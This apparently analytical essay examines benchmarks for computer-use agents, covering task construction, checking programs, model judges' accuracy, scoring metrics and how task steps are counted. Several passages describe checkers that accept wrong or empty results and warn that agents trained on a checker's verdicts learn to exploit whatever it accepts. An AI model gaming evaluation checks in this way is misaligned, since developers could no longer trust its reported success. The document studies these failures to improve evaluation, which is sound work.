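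Zotero's saved data can be used to tell a merge from a deletion. In the forum thread *Questions on Merging Duplicates*, the Zotero developer Dan Stillman explains that merging moves all but the primary item to the trash. Deleting an item can also put it there, but a merge adds a "dc:replaces" relation to the surviving item, which points to the item it replaced. Hassler (2020), in *"dc:replaces" array is incomplete*, reported that Zotero lost some of these relations when he merged items that were themselves the result of merges. Stillman traced the error to version 5.0.86 and fixed it for 5.0.88. The Zotero task involves only one merge, so the error probably wouldn't have affected it, but such errors are a good reason to freeze the version of the application.

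Following the Spider2-V procedure, a second person should then test the checker with correct and incorrect attempts:

| Attempt | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Merge the two entries in the Duplicate Items view, with the full journal name | success |
| Select both entries in the main library and merge them from the context menu, with the full journal name | success |
| Change nothing | failure |
| Delete the first entry | failure |
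| Merge the two entries but keep the abbreviated journal name | failure |
| Merge everything in the Duplicate Items view | failure |

The second attempt is important because Zotero documents both routes. The instruction doesn't require the Duplicate Items view, so the checker shouldn't either.

MAGE's rules would make this task impractical because the agent would start with an empty library and have to create at least the four relevant entries, two collections and two tags before it could merge anything. A script can load the complete library in seconds.

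### Hand-written or generated tasks

Generated tasks are far cheaper. Yoon and colleagues spent about $280 on model fees for the six applications, including the fees for judging the agents' attempts, or 33 cents for each of the 855 tasks they kept. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, a Spider2-V task costs $100 in labor, about 300 times as much.

But the two figures don't cover the same work. The four hours that Cao and colleagues report include the starting state, the checking function and the tests by two other people, whereas a MAGE task is only text. To use it in a benchmark with a final-state check, a designer would still have to write the checker, unless a model wrote that too. DocOS avoids some of this work by using a model judge instead of a separate checker for each task.

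The effect on variety is mixed. A model can work through a long manual section by section and write tasks about obscure functions as easily as common ones, while human authors are more likely to choose functions they know or find interesting. But people usually start from an existing file and often have to save the result, and MAGE's rules exclude such tasks, along with file sharing and work across programs. Spider2-V's tasks, by contrast, can start from prepared files and use 2.5 applications on average. MAGE's limits come from its rules rather than from the model, so designers could relax them if they supplied starting files and better checks.

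The errors also differ. Generated tasks most often fail because of ambiguous instructions or missing objects. Anyone who tries a task will notice a missing file immediately. The printed DocOS tasks more often have vague goals and steps that nobody could perform, which a person trying the task can easily overlook. MAGE's ban on free choices would have exposed the missing command in the Notepad++ task, and its requirement for a visible result would have excluded the Blender explanation.

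It is probably best to have a model draft tasks under strict rules and have people test them. A person given a finished draft with a starting state and a checker should need much less than four hours, although none of the three projects measured this. The testing should include deliberate mistakes, because a model that misreads the manual may put the same error into both the instruction and the checker.

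Agents could do part of the testing too. If any agent completes a task and a person confirms the result, the task is feasible. A task that every agent fails may be impossible or just hard, so a person has to attempt it. Designers who automatically discard such tasks will remove the hardest valid tasks along with the broken ones.

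## Deciding whether the task was completed

Zotero records a merge in its own data, so a short program can check whether an agent merged two entries. Many other tasks leave less clear evidence, and the method of checking can change a weak agent's measured success rate severalfold.

### Programs that check the final state

Cao and colleagues wrote 151 checking functions for the 494 tasks in Spider2-V. They sort them into three kinds:

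- **File comparison.** The function copies a file out of the virtual machine and compares the relevant part with a correct version. For an exported table, for instance, it could compare the values. Some correct answers change over time, so the function downloads the current answer during the check.
- **Query.** The function gets one piece of information from the application. In a task for Airbyte, which copies data between systems, the agent has to set a schedule. The function requests the schedule through Airbyte's programming interface, or opens the settings page in an automated browser and reads it there.
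- **Execution.** The function runs what the agent built, such as the Airflow job, and reads the log to see whether it succeeded.

A designer often needs more than one kind of check. In the PyCharm code extraction task, for example, an agent moves six lines into a new function. Comparing the result with a single correct file would reject an agent that named the function `get_discount` instead of `calc_discount`, even though the instruction doesn't specify a name. Running the program and checking the computed tax would accept both names, but it would also accept an agent that did nothing, because extracting code shouldn't change the result. A reliable check would look for a new function containing the six lines and a call to it in `calculate_tax`, and then run the program.

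### How often these programs are wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models from different companies independently labeled every attempt, using its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then labeled the 74 attempts on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. In 16 attempts (10.7%), the agent had completed the task. In another seven (4.7%), the task or its environment was broken. So 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrong.

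Of the 150 attempts, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. In eight of these, the benchmark's programs had rejected a valid solution, and two more involved broken tasks. One OSWorld task, for example, concerns the battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery. These ten wrong verdicts make up 17.5% of the 57 attempts, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 29%. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures from WorkArena, whose programs check records and fields in the business software ServiceNow. With so few attempts, the true share could still be above 10%, but a well-defined database record is plausibly easier to check than an edited document.

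They looked only at attempts the programs had marked as failures, so they couldn't tell how often the programs pass a failed attempt. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) examines this for OSWorld-Verified. People checked every attempt that the programs had passed and found no errors. They did find successes that the programs had wrongly rejected. For attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, one annotator counted 37 and the other 35, with 34 in common. The main causes were ambiguous instructions and tasks with several valid routes.

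*Veritas* (2026) audited other benchmarks and found mostly the opposite problem. An AI agent read the checking programs' source code and constructed results they might score incorrectly, and the auditors then ran the programs on those results. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, the programs for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. In the programming benchmark DeepSWE, the correct solution with one piece removed got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. In 24 of 146 tasks from a third benchmark, τ²-bench, the database comparison accepted an agent that had done nothing.

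These findings would be compatible even if the benchmarks were the same. The OSWorld-Verified annotators judged what real agents had produced, whereas the *Veritas* auditors searched for wrong results that the program would accept. An agent may never produce such a result by accident, but it becomes much more likely to do so once developers train it on the program's verdicts, since training then rewards anything the program accepts.

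*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, describes audits for both kinds of error. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the program checks only the waypoints, a driving route through the same points would pass. The team looked for such loopholes by hand, with tests written by coding agents, and by examining strong agents' attempts. They also looked for correct solutions that lost points over harmless formatting differences. If they couldn't describe acceptable results precisely enough, they tightened the instruction or dropped the task.

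### What the judge in DocOS counts

DocOS uses a model judge instead of such programs. Liu and colleagues count an attempt as successful if and only if its final state satisfies the goal in the instruction. But in the only judging prompt they print, the judge counts completed steps instead of assessing the final state. The judge receives the instruction, the documented steps and a text record of the attempt. It must return the number of documented steps that the agent "clearly completed or was very close to completing successfully", with an explanation. The prompt also excludes steps that the agent attempted without success, which is hard to reconcile with counting steps that it almost completed.

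Liu and colleagues don't explain how this number becomes a pass or a failure. The obvious rule would be to require every step, but the prompt is also consistent with a lower threshold.

One of their published failures shows how far a step count can be from the final state. The agent had to create a folder for test code in PyCharm and mark it as a Test Sources Root, the label for folders that contain tests. The task has three documented steps:

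1. Create the folder.
2. Right-click it and mark it as a Test Sources Root.
3. Make sure that it has the Test Root icon.

The agent created a folder named `test` and marked it correctly. The judge credited the first two steps but not the third, because the record showed no action that verified the icon. Liu and colleagues classify this as a failure to turn instructions into actions. But the run very probably met their own definition of success, since the folder ended up with the role that the instruction asks for. The third step only tells a human reader to look at the screen, which a list of clicks does not record. A final-state check could have determined whether the task was completed by reading the project's settings, where PyCharm saves each folder's role.

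Step counts can also be too generous. In the Anki task, an agent gets full marks for completing all three steps, although the last step undoes the others. An agent that correctly stops after the first step gets credit for only one of the three.

In another published failure, counting steps probably led to the right verdict. The agent was entering a book chapter in Zotero. It created the entry and filled in both titles, but then changed an existing author line into an editor line instead of adding a new line. The judge credited two of four steps. The missing steps matter here because the entry lost an author line. But readers can't compare the verdict with the goal, because the instruction printed above this attempt is from the PyCharm case.

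Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that when a model judge writes its own scoring criteria, it often adds requirements that the task never stated, and agents lose points even though they did what the user wanted. The effect was the same in the PyCharm case, though there the extra requirement came from the manual. The researchers recommend having the model write the criteria from the task alone, before it sees anything about the attempt, because a model that writes and applies criteria in one step tends to fit them to whatever the agent did.

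They also separate two scores that the DocOS prompt combines. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned for carrying out the parts of the task well. The outcome score is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that does everything right until a login page stops it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. This distinction would help with the Odoo task, whose outcome can depend on Meta's verification. They check separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, because nobody can list them all in advance.

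### How accurate model judges are

In MAGE, Yoon and colleagues use GPT-5.4 as the judge for training and give it the instruction and the last five screenshots. They left out the rest of the record because earlier work had found that judges overlook or invent details when they read a whole attempt. When they tested the judge on 114 OSWorld tasks, it agreed with OSWorld's programs on 91 (79.8%). It agreed on 39 of 47 spreadsheet tasks, 33 of 45 slide tasks and 19 of 22 document tasks. Most disagreements involved tasks with several conditions that the final screenshots didn't fully show.

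The judge's accuracy is hard to infer from the 79.8% agreement because OSWorld's programs reject some valid solutions. The judge was therefore probably right in some of the 23 disagreements, but Yoon and colleagues don't report how many of these were attempts that the judge passed and the programs failed.

Raw agreement can be flattering, too. If an agent completes 17% of its tasks, a "judge" that fails every attempt without looking is right 83% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

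$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes an attempt. A perfect judge has a kappa of 1. The judge that marks every attempt as failed has a kappa of 0 because its 83% agreement equals $p_e$.

*ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training data for GUI agents, and the benchmarks *WindowsWorld* (2026) and *EVIDENT* (2026) also compared their judges' verdicts with people's.

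| Judge | Compared with | Sample | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yoon and colleagues | OSWorld's programs | 114 | 79.8% | not given |
| *ANCHOR* | people | 100 | 87% | not given |
| *WindowsWorld* | people | 100 | not given | 0.83 |
| *EVIDENT* | people | 126 | 91.3% | 0.86 |

The table suggests that a careful judge in 2026 gets about nine in ten verdicts right. It can't be used to rank the judges, because the samples are small (the 95% interval for *ANCHOR* runs from 79% to 92%) and the tasks differ.

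How often the judge agrees with people seems to depend heavily on how it receives the evidence. *EVIDENT* tested the same judge on the same attempts, both with raw screenshots and with relevant evidence extracted from them in an earlier step. The judge agreed with people in 58% to 72% of cases with the raw screenshots and in 89% to 97% with the extracted evidence.

Some errors occur because the result is not visible on the screen. In *WindowsWorld*, the judge passed attempts in which the actions looked successful but another window hid the actual result. It also failed attempts in which the agent reached the goal and then minimized the window. A program that reads the application's data would make neither mistake. Judges that receive only the final screenshot, like those in *CUAAudit* (2026), are probably especially prone to failing successful attempts when the window is minimized.

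Rosset and colleagues found that two older judges were much too lenient on web tasks. The judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark for web agents, passed at least 45% of the failed attempts, and a later one called WebJudge passed at least 22%. Their own judge passed between 1% and 8% of them. It picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, whereas the WebVoyager judge takes in up to 30 at once. It agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

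Yet the WebVoyager judge did well when its developers tested it on 300 tasks, with 85.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.70. The later test used a different judge model and different attempts, and newer agents' failures may look more like successes. A judge's accuracy on one set of attempts is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another. This also applies to MAGE. Yoon and colleagues used a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for the Slack test tasks. That was sensible, because training may have taught the agent to exploit GPT-5.4's mistakes, but they give no accuracy figure for the new judge.

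A short calculation shows what such errors do to a success rate. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that the agent really completes, $\alpha$ the share of failed attempts that the judge passes, and $\beta$ the share of completed attempts that it rejects. The reported success rate is then:

$$p = (1-\beta)\,q + \alpha\,(1-q)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 10%. The reported rates for a weak and a fairly strong agent would be:

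| Really completed | Reported if $\alpha$ = 2% | Reported if $\alpha$ = 22% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 6.4% | 25.4% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 56.0% |

A lenient judge inflates the weak agent's score fivefold and makes the two agents look more alike. Strong agents are affected more by a strict judge, because they complete more tasks that it could wrongly reject.

Liu and colleagues publish no comparison between their judge and human judges, but the formula gives a rough limit on how often their judge passed failed attempts. The weakest agent in DocOS, Aguvis-7B, has a success rate of 1.95%. Even if every one of those passes was a mistake, the judge can hardly have passed more than about 2% of that agent's failures, so it was much less lenient than the WebVoyager judge. It may have been more lenient with better agents, whose failures are harder to recognize. There is no similar limit on how many successes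 it rejected, and the PyCharm folder was probably one of them.

### Scoring the search for the manual page

For the search phase of DocOS, Liu and colleagues use a program instead of a judge. It compares the address $U_i$ that the agent reached in task $i$ with the expected address $U_i^*$ and computes two measures:

$$\mathrm{TUI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left(U_i^* \subseteq U_i\right) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{HPP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathrm{LCP}(S_i^*, S_i)|}{|S_i^*|}$$

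Target URL inclusion (TUI) gives a search 1 point if the address the agent reached contains the full expected address, and 0 otherwise. Extra text at the end, such as a tracking code, therefore doesn't affect the score. Hierarchical path progress (HPP) gives partial credit for getting close. The program splits both addresses at the slashes into the lists $S_i^*$ and $S_i$, counts how many parts match before the first difference (the longest common prefix, or LCP), and divides by the number of parts in the expected address.

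The Blender search for image snapping makes a good test case, because the agent found a page on the right topic and the expected address is wrong. The two addresses split up as follows:

| Part | Expected | Reached | Match |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blender's documentation site | Blender's documentation site | yes |
| 2 | manual | manual | yes |
| 3 | en | en | yes |
| 4 | latest | dev | no |
| 5 | compositing | editors | |
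| 6 | types | video_sequencer | |
| 7 | filter | preview | |
| 8 | sun_beams.html | controls | |
| 9 | | snapping.html | |

Inclusion is 0, and path progress is 3/8, or 0.375. This counts the site name as a part, though Liu and colleagues do not specify whether to do so. Without it, path progress is 2/7, or 0.29. A program that splits the complete address at every slash would also count "https:" and the empty space between the two slashes after it, which gives 5/10.

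Replacing the reference page, which is about sun beams, with the correct one would lower the agent's score, even though the agent found the right topic. If the expected address were the snapping page in the "latest" edition, with otherwise the same path, it would have nine parts. The first three would still match, so path progress would fall to 3/9.

In the IntelliJ IDEA example, the expected address is a Godot page. An agent that opens the correct JetBrains page scores 0 on both measures because even the site names differ.

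Agents can also earn path progress for doing very little. The address of the PyCharm page on extracting methods has four parts, and the manual's front page matches three of them, so an agent that opens the front page and stops gets 0.75. Liu and colleagues list the main documentation address for each application and print one complete task for each of 14 applications. An agent that always stopped at the main address would average 0.48 on these tasks, excluding the IntelliJ IDEA task with the wrong page. The average for the whole benchmark would probably be higher, around 0.6, because half of the tasks come from the two JetBrains manuals, whose pages are directly below the front page.

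Four of the six agents in the main results have path progress between 0.45 and 0.56, so on this measure they did no better than an agent that never looks past the front page. Liu and colleagues interpret these scores to mean that agents often reach the higher levels of the right manual but miss the exact page. That fits UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which has path progress of 0.56 but found the right page in only 2.5% of its searches. It fits Qwen3-VL-8B much less well, because that agent has nearly the same path progress, 0.52, but found the right page in 42% of its searches. If each of those searches earned the full point, its other searches average only about 0.17, so many of them probably never reached the right manual.

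Liu and colleagues added a third measure, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of the retrieved and reference pages. They report a similarity of 0.653 between this measure and the address-based results, and conclude that the addresses are a reasonable guide. But Aguvis-7B scores 0 on both address measures and 27.3 on this one, slightly more than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which scores 26.2. Either Aguvis-7B found useful pages on other websites, or the measure gives about a quarter of the points to unrelated text.

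### Partial credit

Giving points for part of a task is most useful when tasks are long. *OSWORLD 2.0* has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. An agent that did nothing would get the same pass-or-fail score as one that did nearly everything but forgot a final check. *OSWORLD 2.0* therefore divides each task into checkpoints, 27.25 on average. Programs compare the final state with all the checkpoints, so the order in which the agent worked doesn't matter. For criteria that are hard to program, such as whether an email suits its context, a model judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions. These answers make up 11.5% of the total score, and at most half of the score for any one task.

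When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%. Completed tasks earn full credit, so the tasks it didn't complete must have averaged about 43%. A large gap is normal when a task has many checkpoints. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints, it would have a partial score of 95% but complete only a quarter of its tasks.

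The two scores can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Someone who needs an expense claim submitted would care about the completion rate. The partial score is more informative for researchers who work with weak agents, because nearly all of those agents have completion rates close to zero.

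Designers of manual-based tasks could award partial credit in the same way, by checking each part of the required end state. Counting documented steps is a poor substitute, because some are alternatives, warnings or reminders to look at the screen. The designer must also decide which conditions can earn points. In the Zotero task, an agent that does nothing leaves the library's other 38 entries unchanged, so an agent should lose points for changing them but earn none for leaving them alone.

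## How to count the steps in a task

DocOS, Spider2-V and MCPWorld label their tasks easy, medium or hard by the number of steps. They count different things as steps and set different thresholds, so their labels aren't comparable.

### Six quantities called "steps"

The annotator guidelines for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 305 long desktop tasks by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, include a small example in which an agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title to "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. Wang and colleagues divide this task into four subgoals, one for each result.

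Saving the file is one subgoal, but it takes about three atomic actions: pressing a keyboard shortcut, typing a name and pressing Enter. The shortcut opens a dialog, so the agent has to look at the screen again. It can then type the name and press Enter without another look, so the three actions form two groups. An agent that opens the wrong menu first will need more agent steps. If the program offers AI models a function for saving files, a single tool call could be enough.

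Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, introduced the grouped count and also counted single actions for every OSWorld task. The six quantities are:

| Quantity | What counts as one | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Documented steps | an item in the procedure taken from the reference page | the lists that Liu and colleagues give to their judge |
| Fewest atomic actions | a click, key press, scroll, drag or typed string on the shortest known route | Abhyankar and colleagues |
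| Grouped actions | a series of atomic actions that an agent can choose correctly from one screenshot | Abhyankar and colleagues |
| Subgoals | a milestone that someone can check separately | Wang and colleagues |
| Agent steps | a cycle of observing, deciding and acting | the attempts of Yoon and colleagues |
| Tool calls | a request to a function that the program offers to AI models | the agents of Yan and colleagues |

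The number of documented steps depends on how the manual's writer, or whoever shortened the page, divided up the procedure. The minimum number of atomic actions depends on the software and the starting state. The number of steps an agent takes also depends on the agent, so researchers can count those steps only after an attempt.

An agent step can contain more than one atomic action. In Spider2-V, an agent has 15 turns, but the detailed instructions for 86 tasks contain more than 15 actions, so Cao and colleagues encourage agents to give several actions per turn.

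The agents in OSWorld-Pro can do this too, which makes their step counts hard to compare. Kimi K3 took 42 steps per task and GPT-5.6-Sol took 53, but Kimi K3 wrote about three times as much text. Wang and colleagues suggest it tried to do more in each step. It may also have stopped early on some tasks, as it completed only 39%, compared with 75% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

Tool calls correspond even less closely to clicks. Yan and colleagues tested three agents: one limited to the graphical interface and a command line, one limited to tool calls, and one that could use both. They rated the difficulty of tasks for all three by the number of steps a person needs in the graphical interface. A task that takes a person 12 clicks is therefore labeled hard for the tool-calling agent too, even if one call completes it.

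### Three sets of thresholds

| | DocOS | Spider2-V | MCPWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the count covers | probably documented steps | actions in the detailed instruction | steps in a recording of a person |
| Easy | up to 4 (265 tasks, 32%) | up to 5 (98 tasks, 20%) | 0–5 (73 tasks, 36%) |
| Medium | 5–7 (298 tasks, 36%) | 6–15 (310 tasks, 63%) | 5–10 (83 tasks, 41%) |
| Hard | 8 or more (254 tasks, 31%) | more than 15 (86 tasks, 17%) | 10 or more (45 tasks, 22%) |

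A nine-step task is hard in DocOS but medium in MCPWorld and Spider2-V. A 12-step task is hard in DocOS and MCPWorld but medium in Spider2-V. In MCPWorld, a task with exactly 5 or 10 steps fits two difficulty bands, and Yan and colleagues don't say which one they use.

Liu and colleagues cite Spider2-V as a precedent for sorting tasks by steps, but they use much lower thresholds and don't explain why. One likely reason is that their thresholds divide the collection into three groups of similar size. Calling a DocOS task "hard" therefore means little more than that its step count is in the top third of the collection.

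The average hard task in DocOS has 11.56 steps, which would make it medium in Spider2-V. Even if both teams had counted steps the same way, at most 113 of the 254 hard DocOS tasks could also be hard in Spider2-V. Each of the 254 has at least 8 steps, and the average implies that together they have about 904 steps beyond that minimum. A task needs 8 extra steps to reach 16, the minimum for hard in Spider2-V, and 904 divided by 8 is 113.

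The teams almost certainly counted steps differently, though. Cao and colleagues counted the actions in the detailed version of each instruction. Yan and colleagues had annotators record themselves doing each task and told them to work naturally, leave irrelevant content alone and avoid unnecessary scrolling. A recording shows that a person can do the task in that many steps, but someone using a keyboard shortcut might need fewer.

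Liu and colleagues don't say how they counted "required execution steps". They most likely counted the steps in each task's documented list. Their judge uses these lists as the correct procedure, and the 14 complete examples they print have an average of 7.6 listed steps, close to the average of 6.72 for all 817 tasks.

### How OSWorld-Human counted

To measure how many steps agents waste, Abhyankar and colleagues estimated the fewest steps each of the 369 OSWorld tasks requires. Most tasks came with a source, such as a forum answer that explains the solution. Two computer science students translated these explanations into OSWorld's actions. If a task had no source or an ambiguous one, the students worked out the actions themselves and compared the result with OSWorld's correct answer.

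The students made two passes through the tasks, and each checked the other's work until they agreed. They then carried out every list of actions by hand in the OSWorld virtual machine and confirmed that OSWorld's checking program accepted the result. This last check matters because a count on paper can easily omit a click that closes a dialog or selects a cell.

The step counts also depend on two rules about which methods the students could use. They could use keyboard shortcuts, which they expected typical users to know. They couldn't write scripts to solve a task, except in operating-system tasks or where the source used one. A short script can replace dozens of clicks in a spreadsheet, so some counts would be much lower without the second rule.

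Abhyankar and colleagues call their counts the "minimal humanly-perceived steps". Each count is the length of the shortest route that two careful students found, and a shorter one may exist. The published counts reflect the students' final consensus, so they don't show how often the two disagreed at first.

For the grouped count, the students combined consecutive actions that an agent could choose correctly from the same screenshot. Clicking a text field, typing a word and pressing Enter is three single actions but one group. The averages per task are:

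| Application | Single actions | Groups | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LibreOffice Calc | 13.2 | 4.5 | 66% |
| LibreOffice Impress | 7.8 | 4.0 | 49% |
| LibreOffice Writer | 7.5 | 3.2 | 57% |
| Thunderbird | 6.7 | 3.8 | 43% |
| Chrome | 5.8 | 4.3 | 26% |
| VLC | 5.1 | 3.7 | 27% |
| Operating system | 3.9 | 2.0 | 49% |
| VS Code | 3.6 | 2.0 | 44% |
| GIMP | 2.8 | 2.0 | 29% |

Grouping reduces the step count most for Calc tasks because spreadsheet cells stay in place while a person fills them in. In Chrome, a click often opens a new page or a pop-up window, so the agent has to look at the screen again. A Calc task is 3.7 times as long as a VS Code task when measured in single actions, but only 2.3 times as long when measured in groups. Grouping also changes how the applications rank, since Writer tasks have more single actions than Chrome tasks but fewer groups.

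Counting single actions is more useful for studying misplaced clicks, because the agent can miss on any click. Counting groups of actions is more useful for estimating how long a task takes, which depends largely on how many times the agent has to look at the screen and decide what to do. The number of groups is closer to that number. In tests with two 2025 agents, Abhyankar and colleagues found that calls to large models for planning and checking took up most of the time, while carrying out the actions took less than 2% on average.

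### Planned steps and steps taken

In MAGE, the plans for the training tasks average 6.78 steps, while the agent's attempts at those tasks average 33.40. The units are fairly similar, since each planned step is meant to be a single action. However, these averages don't establish that the agent needs five times as many steps as the plan.

Most of that gap could come from failures, however. Only 39.15% of the attempts succeeded, and Yoon and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 steps. If $x$ is the average length of a successful attempt and every failed attempt used all 50 steps, then:

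$$0.3915\,x + 0.6085 \times 50 = 33.40$$

This gives $x \approx 7.6$, hardly more than the plan. Some failed attempts probably ended earlier, in which case the successful ones were longer than 7.6 steps on average. The published numbers don't show by how much, so researchers who want to measure wasted steps should report successful and failed attempts separately.

Attempts at the same task can take very different numbers of steps. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the task required the Format Cells dialog in LibreOffice Calc. Without a plan, UI-TARS-1.5 repeated the same three clicks 16 times and reached the 50-step limit without completing the task. With a plan written without the manual, it opened the dialog through the menus and finished in seven steps. The full system, whose plan drew on the manual, used the shortcut Ctrl+1 and finished in five.

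Long attempts often contain loops. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent, GTA1, that had to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. It used all 100 of its allowed steps and wasted 72 of them in ten loops. Its planning model produced the right plan, but a second model, which turns the plan into screen coordinates, kept choosing the wrong place. Nobody could have predicted those 72 steps from the manual's length or the shortest route.

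The number of steps an agent takes also depends on the input it receives. Abhyankar and colleagues ran Agent S2 on one task from each of nine applications with three kinds of input. In the GIMP task, it took 49 steps with screenshots alone, 17 with an added text description of the interface, and 12 when the screenshots also had numbered labels. In the Writer task, the text description instead raised the count from 21 to 50, the maximum.

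OSWorld-Pro's tasks are longer, with 9.2 subgoals on average. Human-annotated attempts at them averaged 55.1 agent steps, or about six per subgoal. This ratio doesn't reliably convert subgoals to steps, because the agents never attempted 23% of the subgoals and their effort on the rest varied widely. Completed subgoals took 6.2 steps on average, compared with 18.7 for subgoals an agent made some progress on but never finished and 18.8 for subgoals that were impossible in the test environment.

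The number of steps also depends heavily on the agent. In Wang and colleagues' later tests, GPT-5.6-Sol needed 4.9 steps for each subgoal it completed, Claude Sonnet 5 needed 9.9 and Minimax M3 needed 21.2. An agent that takes more steps isn't necessarily less successful, since Claude Sonnet 5 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.6-Sol (76.4% against 74.8%).

Abhyankar and colleagues summarize the waste in one widely quotable figure: leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. But they obtained it by dividing an agent's success rate by its weighted efficiency score (WES), which also includes a penalty for failures:

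$$\mathrm{WES} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{h_i}{a_i}\right)\left(1-\frac{\bar a_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

For task $i$, $r_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, $h_i$ is the human step count and $a_i$ is the agent's. The average length of a failed attempt is $\bar a_{\text{fail}}$, and $S$ is the step budget. The best agent had a success rate of 41.4%. Its WES was 15.6% with single actions and 9.6% with groups, so its success rate was 2.7 and 4.3 times its WES, respectively.

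Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks in exactly as many steps as a human, and uses half of its step budget whenever it fails. Its WES is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Dividing 40 by 20 makes it look as if the agent took twice as many steps as necessary, although it took no extra steps on the tasks it completed. The figures of 2.7 and 4.3 therefore combine detours on completed tasks with long failures, so they aren't ratios of step counts.

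Yoon and colleagues avoid needing a human step count in training by comparing attempts at the same task. A successful attempt earns a reward of 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.1. The shortest attempt at a task gets the full bonus if it succeeds, and the longest gets none. This encourages shorter routes, but it can't show how much longer even the best attempt is than the shortest possible one.

### One Godot task counted four ways

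A single documented step can contain several settings. In one DocOS task, the agent has to build a heads-up display, the score and messages that appear on top of a game, in the game engine Godot. The task has 17 documented steps, and the third includes six settings for the label that shows the score: its text, horizontal alignment, vertical alignment, font, font size and anchor (the part of the screen to which the label is attached).

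One plausible way to carry out this documented step is:

| Part | Atomic actions | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Select the label | click it in the list of objects | 1 |
| Text | click the field, type 0 | 2 |
| Horizontal alignment | open the list, choose Center | 2 |
| Vertical alignment | open the list, choose Center | 2 |
| Font | open Theme Overrides, open Fonts, open the font menu, choose Load, double-click the file | 5 |
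| Font size | open Font Sizes, click the field, type 64, press Enter | 4 |
| Anchor | open the list of presets, choose Center Top | 2 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

That makes one documented step, six subgoals (if each setting counts as one) and about 18 atomic actions. The actions form about 11 groups, because the agent has to look again each time a list, menu or file window opens. The numbers of actions and groups depend on the version of Godot, which panels are already open and whether the agent has to scroll.

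Elsewhere in the same task, the agent needs fewer actions than there are documented steps. Documented steps 8, 9 and 10 each require a function in the same script. An agent could type all three functions as one string, which counts as one atomic action, if the editor's automatic indentation doesn't spoil the code. Documented step 2 needs no action if the agent has followed step 1 correctly, because step 2 only repeats which objects the display should contain.

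In the DocOS task on merging duplicates in Zotero, half of the eight documented steps are background, options or alternatives that need no action. Counting all eight steps puts the task in the hard band, but counting only the other four would put it in the easy band.

By contrast, an IntelliJ IDEA task is easy by the DocOS thresholds because it has four documented steps. The agent has to generate a WSDL file, which describes a web service, from a Java class. Even if it accepts every default, it needs five clicks: one to select the class, three to reach the command through the menus and one on OK. If it has to enter a name and an address for the service, it needs about nine actions. The "easy" IntelliJ task can therefore take more actions than the "hard" Zotero task, which needs four clicks by the shortest documented route.

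### A procedure for counting

Researchers who want to compare tasks by length should probably count the fewest atomic actions that can complete each task, because documented steps vary too much and the number of steps an agent takes depends on the agent. They need rules for counting these actions, and the repaired Zotero task, in which an agent merges two entries for an article and keeps the full journal name, is a useful test of those rules.

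1. **Fix the action set.** DocOS has 16 actions, three of which (WAIT, FAIL and DONE) don't operate the interface, so the count should exclude them. With DONE, the four-click Zotero task would have five steps and become medium. The definition of a drag also matters. In DocOS, a drag starts from the pointer's current position, so selecting lines of code takes a move and a drag. The UI-TARS-1.5 action set listed by Yoon and colleagues includes the starting point in the drag, so the same selection takes one action.

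2. **Fix the starting state.** This includes the software version, window size, open panels and existing data. In the Zotero task, the program is open and both entries are visible without scrolling. If the agent had to start Zotero or scroll to the entries, the count would be higher.

3. **Fix the rule for choosing a route.** A reasonable rule is to use the shortest documented route through the graphical interface, allow the shortcuts in the manual and exclude scripts. The counters should also record the other documented routes.

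4. **Have two people count separately.** Each should carry out the actions in the test environment while a program logs them, and a final-state check should confirm the result. Neither should see the other's count beforehand.

5. **Report the range and the disagreement.** The published data should include the shortest count for each task, the counts for other documented routes and both people's original numbers. A consensus reached later can't replace these, because it hides how uncertain the counts were.

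The Zotero task shows why the third rule is necessary. The agent can merge the duplicate entries in four actions by clicking the Duplicate Items view, one of the entries, the version with the full journal name and the Merge button. The other documented route starts in the main library, where the agent has to select both entries by holding down Ctrl. DocOS has no single action for this, so the agent clicks the first entry, presses Ctrl, clicks the second entry and releases Ctrl. It then right-clicks, chooses Merge Items, selects the right version and clicks Merge. This route takes eight actions, which changes the task from easy to hard.

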